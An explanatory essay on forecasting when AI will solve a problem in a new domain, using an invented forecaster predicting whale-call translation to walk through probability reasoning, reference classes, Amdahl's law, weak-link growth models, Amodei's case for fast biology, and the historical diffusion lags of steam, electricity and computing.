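# Predicting when a general-purpose technology will solve a problem in a new domain

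## The inference from fast progress to a date

Technology forecasters often see a general-purpose technology such as machine learning improve quickly at one kind of work (the source domain) and confidently predict that it will solve a particular problem in another kind (the target domain) by a given year. This is the timing inference. Economists and historians have studied how technologies spread between industries, and psychologists have studied how people estimate dates, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how far to trust the inference.

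Take an invented speaker, Dana. For two years she has used language models, the AI systems that read and write text, and has watched them go from clumsy mistakes to long pieces of competent work. In 2026 she says that AI will translate the calls of whales by 2030. (People have published dated predictions about animal communication a good deal like hers.) If someone asked her why, she would probably point to the progress and stop there. Written out, her reasoning has four premises:

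1. AI is improving fast where people measure it.
2. Researchers can apply AI to whale calls.
3. AI will improve at whale calls about as fast as it has improved at text.
4. Nothing else that the translation requires takes longer than that.

Therefore somebody will translate whale calls by 2030, and Dana is close to certain of it.

Her two years of watching are relevant to the first premise. The other premises depend on whales and the people who study them. AI can help only if the calls carry something that a person could translate and researchers have enough recordings to learn from. For the fast progress to carry over to whales, researchers also need a way to tell a good translation from a bad one, which is easy with French but much harder with sperm whale calls. The work may also contain a bottleneck, a step that the technology does not speed up and that limits the pace of the whole project.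 If biologists had to follow the same animals for ten years to learn what they were doing when they called, a better model would not reduce that time.

Even if Dana is right on all four counts, she can't predict a date from the rate of progress without also knowing how much progress translation requires. If AI's performance on whale calls doubles every year, as it does on text, translation will take three years if it needs eight times today's performance, but about ten if it needs a thousand times. Dana has no estimate of how much improvement is needed, and she can't have one until she settles what would count as translating a whale.

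### What Dana might be claiming

The weakest thing she could mean is that the translation will come sooner with AI than without it. For that to be true, AI has to be useful on whale calls and speed up a step that is holding up the work. The claim can hold even if AI improves more slowly on whale calls than on text and other steps take longer. But it may still fail. Suppose recording the whales takes fifteen years and building the model takes ten. If researchers do one after the other, using AI to cut the model-building to one year shortens the project from twenty-five years to sixteen. If they do both at once, the project takes fifteen years with or without AI.

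She might instead give the date a probability, such as a 40 per cent chance by 2030. All four premises and the distance then matter, but she can be unsure of any of them as long as her probability reflects the doubt. Suppose she gives the first premise 90 per cent, and each later one 90 per cent on the assumption that those before it are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. If a premise fails, someone might still translate whale communication, perhaps through a biologist's discovery that doesn't depend on AI. If she gives that a 20 per cent chance, and assumes success is certain when all four premises hold, her total is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.2, or roughly 73 per cent, which is well short of certainty even though she was fairly confident of each premise.

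She said it would almost certainly happen by 2030. To be 95 per cent confident of that from the four premises alone, she would have to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each, and also sure that the distance is short enough to cover in four years.

The hazard rate, the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open, also shows how far apart these claims are. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of a solution within four years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. (The 5 per cent is made up; lists of open problems with known solution dates can supply measured rates.) The number by which a technology multiplies the hazard rate is its speed-up factor. If AI has a speed-up factor of three, the rate rises to 15 per cent and the four-year chance to about 48 per cent. So Dana could be right that AI makes the translation three times as likely in any given year, and the chance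 of having it by 2030 would still be slightly less than half. For a 95 per cent chance within four years, the hazard rate would have to be about 53 per cent, which requires a speed-up factor of more than ten.

Whether to take a person's "95 per cent" at face value depends on their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 95 per cent to each of a hundred events and sixty of them happen, she is badly calibrated. Calibration can only be judged from a record of predictions, not from one prediction about whales.

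### Does it help that AI is general-purpose?

Dana's reasoning is appealing partly because AI seems to be useful for nearly everything. Economists call such a technology general-purpose. In *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper published in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined the term by three features: many sectors use the technology as an input, it has an inherent potential to keep improving, and its improvement makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it, which they called innovational complementarity.

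Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Many industries used electric motors for rotary motion, and both the motors and the current grew cheaper and better over decades. Electric motors also led to complementary changes in factory design. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own small motor, managers could place machines to suit the flow of work, and they redesigned their factories to do so.

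The redesign was a complementary innovation, a further invention or reorganisation that a particular use needs before the technology delivers its benefits there. If AI is general-purpose in the economists' sense, part of its value in whale research will come from things that whale researchers have yet to invent, which seems to weaken Dana's premise that nothing else takes longer. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg do give her some reason to think that AI could solve an unlikely problem. Sewing and polishing did not look like jobs for rotary motion before engineers made them so, and hardly anyone would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. But these examples don't help her predict when that will happen, because people failed to foresee them.

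The economic historian Alexander Field questioned the category of general-purpose technology in 2011. He objected that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have enormous effects, while one with countless uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, can have trivial ones. He also doubted whether steam, electricity and computing have enough history in common to share a label. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey answer him in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* with a longer definition. A general-purpose technology must complement the technologies that support it, those it makes possible, and some that transform society; it must also have no close substitutes, have a wide array of applications, and start out crude. The pen fails because it has many substitutes. They accept that the boundary is "a matter of degree", but compare it with the line between a monopoly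 and a market of several firms, which economists find useful even though it is also blurred.

In a 2004 study, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. According to *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007), they compared American patents from the 1920s in four groups (electricity, chemicals, mechanical and other). They counted a patent as original if it cited few earlier ones, and as general if later inventions in many different industries cited it. Electricity patents were more original than the rest when granted, but patents from 1976 to 2002 cited them less often, and the ones that did came from a narrower range of industries. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity does not qualify.

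Kander and colleagues reply that inventors stop citing what has become common knowledge, so nobody who patents a machine with a plug cites the electrical patents of the 1880s. That seems right, and it seriously weakens this test. But Bekar and colleagues, who also defend the category, hold that evidence can show that a technology has the defining characteristics, whereas a failure to find them shows only that nobody has found them yet. This makes it so hard to rule a technology out that the category is not much of a guide to the future. Petralia (2018) mentions a patent study in which a gene-recombining method did pass, but calls the evidence inconclusive. It allows that either no technology meets the theory's criteria or the current measures cannot identify the ones that do.

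Researchers also disagree about what general-purpose technologies do for an economy. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), asking what kind of technology generative AI is, contrast general-purpose technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting them. But Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared factories' use of electric power in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century and found no general boost to productivity, with gains varying widely between countries. Bekar and colleagues would leave such effects out of the definition, because lasers meet all their criteria but entered the existing economy with little disruption.

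Dana can leave most of this to the economists. If AI is a general-purpose technology, that is some reason to expect it to be useful on whale calls and to lead to a translation sooner. But no definition of the term implies how fast progress will be in a particular field.

Technologies also tend to get the label "general-purpose" late. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no definite moment when it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology but never became efficient enough to spread. Lessons drawn from the famous cases therefore come from technologies that succeeded.

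### Learning from similar cases

Dana could set her four premises aside and look at how similar predictions have turned out. That would give her a base rate, which is how often, or how soon, similar past cases ended in the outcome she is forecasting. If 12 of 40 earlier projects to decode animal calls had met their deadlines (these numbers are also invented), the base rate would be 30 per cent. The 40 projects are her reference class, the past cases she counts as similar. If she narrowed it to the 10 projects on whales, and one of those had met its deadline, the rate would drop to 10 per cent.

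Psychologists call the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take the inside view, anchoring their forecasts on their plans and the scenarios they can imagine, and are too optimistic as a result. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone who can do a fifth of a project a day expects to finish in five days. But she finished all her earlier projects just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, so on the outside view she should expect to take thirty days.

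Daniel Kahneman's own example of the outside view is a textbook he was writing with colleagues. As Collins retells it in *The outside view*, one colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. Kahneman warns against relying on this example. In McKinsey Quarterly he calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke and argues more generally that, with a properly chosen reference class, the outside view gives an estimate in roughly the right range. The forecaster then adjusts that estimate for the details of the case. For example, someone guessing a woman's height should start from the average for women in her city, then raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

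The method works best where there are many similar cases. Collins reports that planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51 per cent, a figure based on many finished railways. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects, which forecasters have used to adjust cost estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. Whale translation has no comparable set of past cases, so Dana would have to decide what it resembles, and different choices would lead to different forecasts. She might choose tasks on which language models improved quickly once people began to measure them, which would suggest an early date. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology), groups AI with steam, electricity and personal computers, which took decades to have a large, wide impact. He recalls that people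 who said in the late 1990s that the old rules no longer applied to the internet were mostly wrong. But he lists few cases, and he is comparing effects across an economy, which may take longer than solving one scientific problem. Dana could also choose open problems in biology, or dates that technology companies have announced for their products.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects more than the definition of probability as a frequency. It returns in other forms for rival interpretations, including the one on which a probability is a person's degree of belief, so Dana would still face it if she said that 95 per cent is simply how sure she feels. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference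 Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from predicting many at once, where statistics and machine learning have more to offer. A date for whale translation is a single case. Dana can try several reference classes and say which ones she tried before she settled on a number. If one gives her 10 per cent and another 60, they give her no good reason to say 95.

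## Economic models of when speed carries over

Dana assumed that AI would improve at whale calls about as fast as it has at text, and that no other part of the translation would take longer. Economists have models that are relevant to both assumptions. The simplest, Amdahl's law, comes from computer engineering and gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1−s) + s/k) times faster.

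A 12-year project might consist of four years of design, seven of testing and one of approval. Making design ten times faster would cut the project to 8.4 years. Because design is a third of the original time, the overall speedup is 1/(2/3 + 1/30), or about 1.43. If AI made design instantaneous, the project would still take eight years. Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster would save only about four more months, whereas halving the testing time would save three and a half years.

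A designer would see a four-year job shrink to five months and might well make the timing inference on a small scale, concluding that the whole project would soon take little more than a year.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that faster design doesn't change the eight years the other steps take. Either assumption may be false. Better designs might pass their tests sooner, or a large number of new designs might create a queue at the testing lab.

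### Weak links

In Amdahl's law a slow step only adds time, but some work fails altogether when one part fails. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, which are rubber seals, too brittle to hold. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts. In Kremer's model, a product's expected value depends on how well workers do each task, multiplied across all the tasks. If nine tasks each go right 95 per cent of the time and a tenth goes right half the time, the chance of a sound product is 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 32 per cent. Bringing the tenth task up to 95 per cent raises that chance to about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from perfecting the other nine.

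*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies a related idea to whole economies. In its model, output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. The elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below one, even an unlimited supply of some tasks can't replace the rest, so the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, limit output.

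The model reproduces a pattern that William Baumol described in 1967, which economists call cost disease. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy as their products get cheaper, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up a larger share. So the better AI gets at something, the less further improvement at it adds to growth. Aghion and colleagues argue that this effect can prevent runaway growth even when AI automates the production of new ideas.

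Charles Jones, one of the three, has since quantified the effect of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and left the others unchanged. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output grows by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of one half, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent.

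They also try a much bigger case, in which AI takes over all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in GDP from infinite productivity in a third of the economy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (their main assumption) | about 19 per cent (the draft prints 18) |
| 0.5 | 50 per cent |
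| 0.75 | about 240 per cent |

The middle row is another example of Amdahl's law. Design also took up a third of the 12-year project, and making it instantaneous let the project run 50 per cent faster.

Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over time, with AI automating both ordinary production and research. In one version, machines improve at the rate seen across American private business since 1950, and economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. So the same weak-link equations can produce dramatic change within 35 years or none for 50, depending on how fast machines improve outside computing.

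The historical inputs are also less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks each industry had automated in a given year, a step they call "heroic measurement".

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. But someone can accept weak links and still expect fast growth. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. He expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, but he compares them to energy shortages and doubts that many will involve human labour.

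All these results are about the size of the economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist repeats his comparison with computing, in which a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. That is a good reason to doubt a forecast of explosive growth but a much weaker reason to doubt one about a single problem, since chess programs went from amateur level to far beyond the world champion over the same fifty years.

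### One field at a time

Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the 2019 chapter, offers a model closer to Dana's question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research in a field as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. In his model, how much AI speeds up the field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

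For the last of these he mostly uses an elasticity of one half. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated this elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was below one in all of them, with a median of about one half. They compared research teams made up of different people, so the estimate is only indirect evidence of what happens when a machine improves.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law gives a factor of 1.5 for a third of the work, and the lab gains a second factor of 1.5 by moving the money it saves on machines to its human tasks. If AI does only half of the non-human work, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges does the rest, research would go only 1.44 times faster.

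The second factor of 1.5 matters for predicting dates. A lab can spend its savings on more researchers, but those researchers can't make a seven-year test finish in five years. Amdahl's figure is therefore the better guide when the slow step is a wait.

The gains become large only when AI takes over tasks from people. If an infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of human researchers' tasks, the field would move at most four times faster. The limit rises to nine times if it took over half, and to 225 times at 90 per cent. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to do slightly more than half of the human tasks, however capable it is. As its share rises further, machines need a smaller productivity gain to reach the same speed-up. They must become about 100 times more productive if AI does 60 per cent of the human tasks, but only ten times if it does 80 per cent.

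Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at their actual rate. For Dana, this means that fast progress on text matters much less to whale research than evidence that AI can take over whale researchers' tasks.

Benjamin Jones suggests taking an important task in any field that has already become vastly faster and checking whether the field sped up with it. His computer can invert a matrix (a large table of numbers) for a statistical analysis in a minute, when doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

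### When speed should carry over

These models suggest that AI itself will improve more quickly in a domain with plenty of data and a quick, cheap way to check answers. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that Daron Acemoglu distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks, which have an objective check, from hard-to-learn ones, which need judgement about the context. An AI system can practise a task millions of times if a computer can mark every attempt, but not if an expert has to spend a week on each answer. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) likewise treats human judgement as indispensable for some scientific tasks, particularly where data are sparse.

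The whole problem can be solved at the AI's speed only if the work also avoids slow physical experiments and needs few complementary innovations. Even if an AI system designs a perfect experiment on mice, the mice still take time to grow. If hospitals need new equipment before they can use a treatment, discovering the treatment faster won't make the equipment arrive sooner.

AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had most of these advantages. It could learn from decades of published structures, and researchers could compare its answers with laboratory measurements. They wanted the prediction itself, so the problem didn't end with a long experiment. Turning a protein's shape into a medicine is much harder to speed up, because researchers still have to find a compound that works and test it in cells, animals and people. Both problems are in biology and AlphaFold helps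 with both, but a forecaster would have learned little from the first about when the second would be solved. Benjamin Jones makes a similar distinction between fields. He expects that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

Even if a problem meets every condition, we cannot predict when it will be solved, because nobody knows in advance how much better a system must be to prove a particular conjecture.

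### Amodei's case for fast biology

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues that speed can carry over even to a field full of slow experiments. He predicts that AI could give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. Much like the economists, he starts from the premise that research may be short of something other than intelligence, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

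He lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often can't plan an experiment until the previous one has finished. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and ethical limits slow some work down, and the laws of physics rule some things out.

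But Amodei thinks that intelligence can get around most of these limits, given time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger accelerator sooner, or design better clinical trials. In terms of Amdahl's law, he thinks AI could eventually shorten the other eight years of the 12-year project too.

He also has in mind millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It would do everything that biologists do, including inventing methods and running experiments through lab robots or human assistants. He complains that people keep picturing AI as a tool for analysing data, which would certainly make them expect much less of it. In Benjamin Jones's model, an AI that took over nearly all human tasks could indeed speed up a field more than a hundredfold.

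He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks biologists could make them at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries came from small projects that nobody thought promising. He also believes most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at the same time.

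Amodei doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because experiments and new equipment take time and rarely work the first time. He says clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. A drug with a large effect would need less testing. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

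This is a serious argument, and CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that was delayed until someone had the idea. But Amodei chose his examples from discoveries that succeeded, and he doesn't count how many were delayed by the need for an instrument or a long experiment. The vaccine trials were quick partly because the virus was infecting so many people that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, they would have to wait for people who didn't take it to fall ill.

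Benjamin Jones opens his paper with a quotation from Amodei and gives a formal answer to Amodei's question about the value of extra intelligence. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, even millions of cheap AI geniuses can't speed research up tenfold while people must still do more than half of the tasks they do now. So Jones and Amodei mainly differ over how much of a biologist's work AI could take on. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* objects that new ideas will still face barriers when people try to use them, and that economies have already added many researchers. Amodei partly answers the first point by arguing that medicines generally do reach patients once developed.

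Even if Amodei is right about biology as a whole, it would be hard to predict the date of a single cure from his argument, because a large part of his speed-up comes from doing many things at once. A company that runs ten of the 12-year projects in parallel gets ten results instead of one, but it still waits 12 years for the first. The extra attempts make it more likely that one will succeed, but they don't shorten any project. To finish such a project in a little over a year, the company would have to cut testing from seven years to about one and make design and approval almost instantaneous.

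His 5 to 10 years also start only when the powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

### Which step will hold up the work?

A forecaster who uses any of these models has to answer this question herself. For Amdahl's law she needs the share of the work that AI speeds up, and for the weak-link models she needs a list of tasks and an elasticity. She can usually find out how people spend their time now, but AI will change the proportions. In the 12-year project, testing takes 58 per cent of the time at the start and 83 per cent once design is ten times faster. Further progress in design then brings the finish date forward by less and less, while a modest improvement in testing would bring it forward a lot.

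Benjamin Jones thinks researchers could measure the important quantities for a particular field, partly by testing AI on the tasks people in it perform. That would be better than extrapolating from text to whales. But Dana couldn't tell from a list of today's tasks how long each one will remain hard to speed up. Biologists might replace a slow animal test with a fast one next year, or they might still use the slow one in 2060.

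Past data can't settle this even for the whole American economy. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to data from 1950 to 2023 and tried three assumptions about the tasks that AI will never take over. In the version based on private business, growth follows nearly the same path under all three for the next 75 years, then explodes under one and sinks to a low rate under another.

Dana has less information, because she doesn't know whether recording the whales, watching them or checking the translation will be the slowest step. Factory owners needed decades to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, and they couldn't have predicted that from these equations.

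## How long steam, electricity and computing took to change other industries

Factory owners who were slow to rearrange their buildings already had working electric motors. Economic historians have measured such delays for steam, electricity and computing. They usually count the years from the first practical machine to a clear rise in productivity, which is how much an industry or country produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Their estimates range from about 25 to about 100 years, partly because the technologies differed and partly because historians can choose different start and end points.

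### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and for sixty years it made very little difference to the British economy as a whole. In 1830 steam engines supplied 165,000 horsepower, the same as water power. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam added each year to the growth of output per British worker. He combines the effect of having more steam machinery with the savings that came as the machinery improved. His estimates, in percentage points a year, are:

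| Use of steam | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines in mills, mines and so on | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | none | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Steamships | trivial | trivial | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The total peaked between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years in one place and about 100 in another. Both figures are reasonable, because the peak period began 81 years after the 1769 patent and ended 101 years after. The delay is nearly 140 years if counted from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a cruder steam engine to pump water out of mines.

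The delay also depended on what people used steam for. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s. Railways made their largest contribution within 40 years of that first line. Mills and mines had steam engines long before 1830, but those engines contributed most after 1870. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

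Early steam engines burned too much coal to beat water power in many places. Newcomen's used about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour and Watt's used 12.5. High-pressure engines eventually cut this to 5, and Cornish engineers were using them in tin mines early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive in Cornwall. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so the Cornish design didn't pay there. High pressure became worthwhile in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The progress took decades to carry over from the source domain, Cornish mining, to the target domain, cotton, even though both used the same kind of machine.

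The cost of steam power also fell unevenly. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. In 1830, a mill owner looking back over the previous thirty years would have had little reason to expect a 60 per cent drop over the next forty.

Crafts leaves out some indirect benefits, such as the larger factories that better engines made possible. He thinks including them would make steam's effect look even later, since most probably came after 1850.

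### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company was running a large power station in New York by 1882, and factories began to use electric motors at about the same time. But electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power in 1899, as David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Steam engines provided about 80 per cent at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). Electricity's share rose to just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

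For about three decades, American manufacturers' productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Then, between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) finds that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the surge. The surge was much weaker outside manufacturing. Over the decade, productivity rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing but only 14 per cent in farming.

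At first, most factory owners added electric motors to the equipment they had. In this arrangement, called group drive, one motor turned a shaft that ran a group of machines. Owners redesigned factories only when they adopted unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. The new buildings could be single-storey and lightly built because their walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

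Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Their steam- and water-powered factories could run for many more years, so scrapping them made no financial sense. Electricity from power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, when utilities built large regional networks. To do this, the utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments. The 1920s were then a good time to invest, and firms built new factories designed for electric power.

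David and Wright argue that even this doesn't fully explain the surge. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States before 1914. The war stopped them, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 then kept most of them out. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, workers changed jobs less often, and the new factories made better use of experienced staff. Even an engineer who knew everything about electric motors in 1900 could not have predicted when the surge would come, because its timing depended on a world war and immigration laws.

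### Computing

To compare electricity with computing, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a chapter also called *General Purpose Technologies*, date each one's arrival to the year it reached a 1 per cent share in the median industry, measured by horsepower for electricity and by the value of equipment and software for computing. That gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing, the year Intel introduced its first microprocessor. They admit that other starting points are possible. Edison's power station was running in 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election.

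By Jovanovic and Rousseau's measures, computing spread more slowly than electricity, even though its price fell at least 100 times as fast. They suggest that the falling price may have been one cause of the slow spread, since a firm may do best to wait if a computer will be much cheaper in two years. Fast progress in a technology can therefore sometimes delay its use, which makes the timing harder to predict. But American households took up the personal computer about as quickly as they had taken up electricity, and their main barrier was probably learning to use it.

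In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, by David, gives one measure by which American productivity growth fell from 1.45 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 per cent between 1966 and 1989. Crafts finds this less puzzling than Solow did, and for him the real puzzle may be why people expected so much so soon. Computing and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth in output per worker between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. The way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality exaggerates the difference, but computing's contribution is still larger without the adjustment. From 1996 to 2001 that contribution was about 1.8 points a year.

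Some of the delay may also be an error in the statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that when a new general-purpose technology arrives, the statistics first understate productivity growth and later overstate it.

Imagine an insurer whose 100 clerks process 100,000 claims a year. It installs computers, and ten of the clerks spend the next year working out new procedures and training the others. The same staff process only 90,000 claims that year, so productivity seems to have fallen by 10 per cent, ignoring the cost of the computers. But the insurer has also produced new procedures and a trained workforce, which are valuable and which official statistics mostly don't count as output. The following year, all 100 clerks process claims again and complete 115,000, so productivity seems to have risen by 28 per cent. This overstates the gain, because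 some of the extra claims are a return on the previous year's training, which nobody counted as an input. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. It disappears once firms are investing in procedures and training at a steady rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the size of these hidden investments. If a firm's market value rises by more than the cost of the equipment it has bought, they treat the difference as the value of things like training and new procedures. After correcting for such investments, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. The method relies on investors valuing firms correctly, so it will overestimate these investments if technology shares are overpriced.

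The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity figures are flat, but it is much less useful for predicting when they will improve. In its early years, a technology that will raise productivity in a decade looks the same in the official figures as one that firms are wasting their money on.

Jovanovic and Rousseau used the similarity between electricity and computing to forecast higher growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon compared the same two technologies and expected computing to fall short of electricity. By 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues were trying to explain why productivity growth had been slow over the previous decade. Jovanovic and Rousseau's forecast runs to 2050, but so far it looks too optimistic.

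### How much the delays vary

Steam took about 80 years to pay off and electricity, by Crafts's count, about 40. A forecaster who applied those delays to computing in 1971, the year of Intel's chip, would have predicted a payoff in 2051 based on steam or 2011 based on electricity. American productivity growth picked up in about 1996, 25 years after the chip. If she had counted from the election-night computer of 1952 instead, she would have predicted 1992 based on electricity, which is nearly right. But she could not have known in advance that 1952 was the better starting point or that electricity was the better precedent.

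*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Countries have adopted newer technologies sooner, so the 45-year average doesn't apply directly to something invented today. The lags also vary a great deal between technologies and between countries. Shorter lags are a reason to expect an earlier date, but they don't justify more confidence in any particular year unless the lags have also become more alike.

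*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* similarly concludes, from the uneven gains from electric power, that calling something a general-purpose technology is of limited help in predicting growth.

The order in which industries adopt a technology is easier to predict than the dates. Jovanovic and Rousseau ranked 15 American manufacturing industries by how much of their power was electric. The rankings for 1899 and 1909 had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order, and those for 1899 and 1929 had a correlation of 0.72. Computing shows a similar pattern across 62 industries, with a correlation of 0.68 between 1971 and 2001. But by 1975, computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of the capital in the six leading industries, while some others hardly used them until after 1985. A forecaster in 1975 could have made a decent guess at which industries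 would come next, but couldn't have worked out from the ranking whether they would take five years or fifteen.

### Will AI spread faster?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, much as electricity did. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly, but people and organisations are slow to change how they work.

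The usual reply is that AI can spread without a new network. Electricity required power stations and wires, which were slow to reach rural homes. It took 35 years to reach nearly 70 per cent of American homes, by Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates. AI reaches people through the phones, computers and internet connections they already have. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

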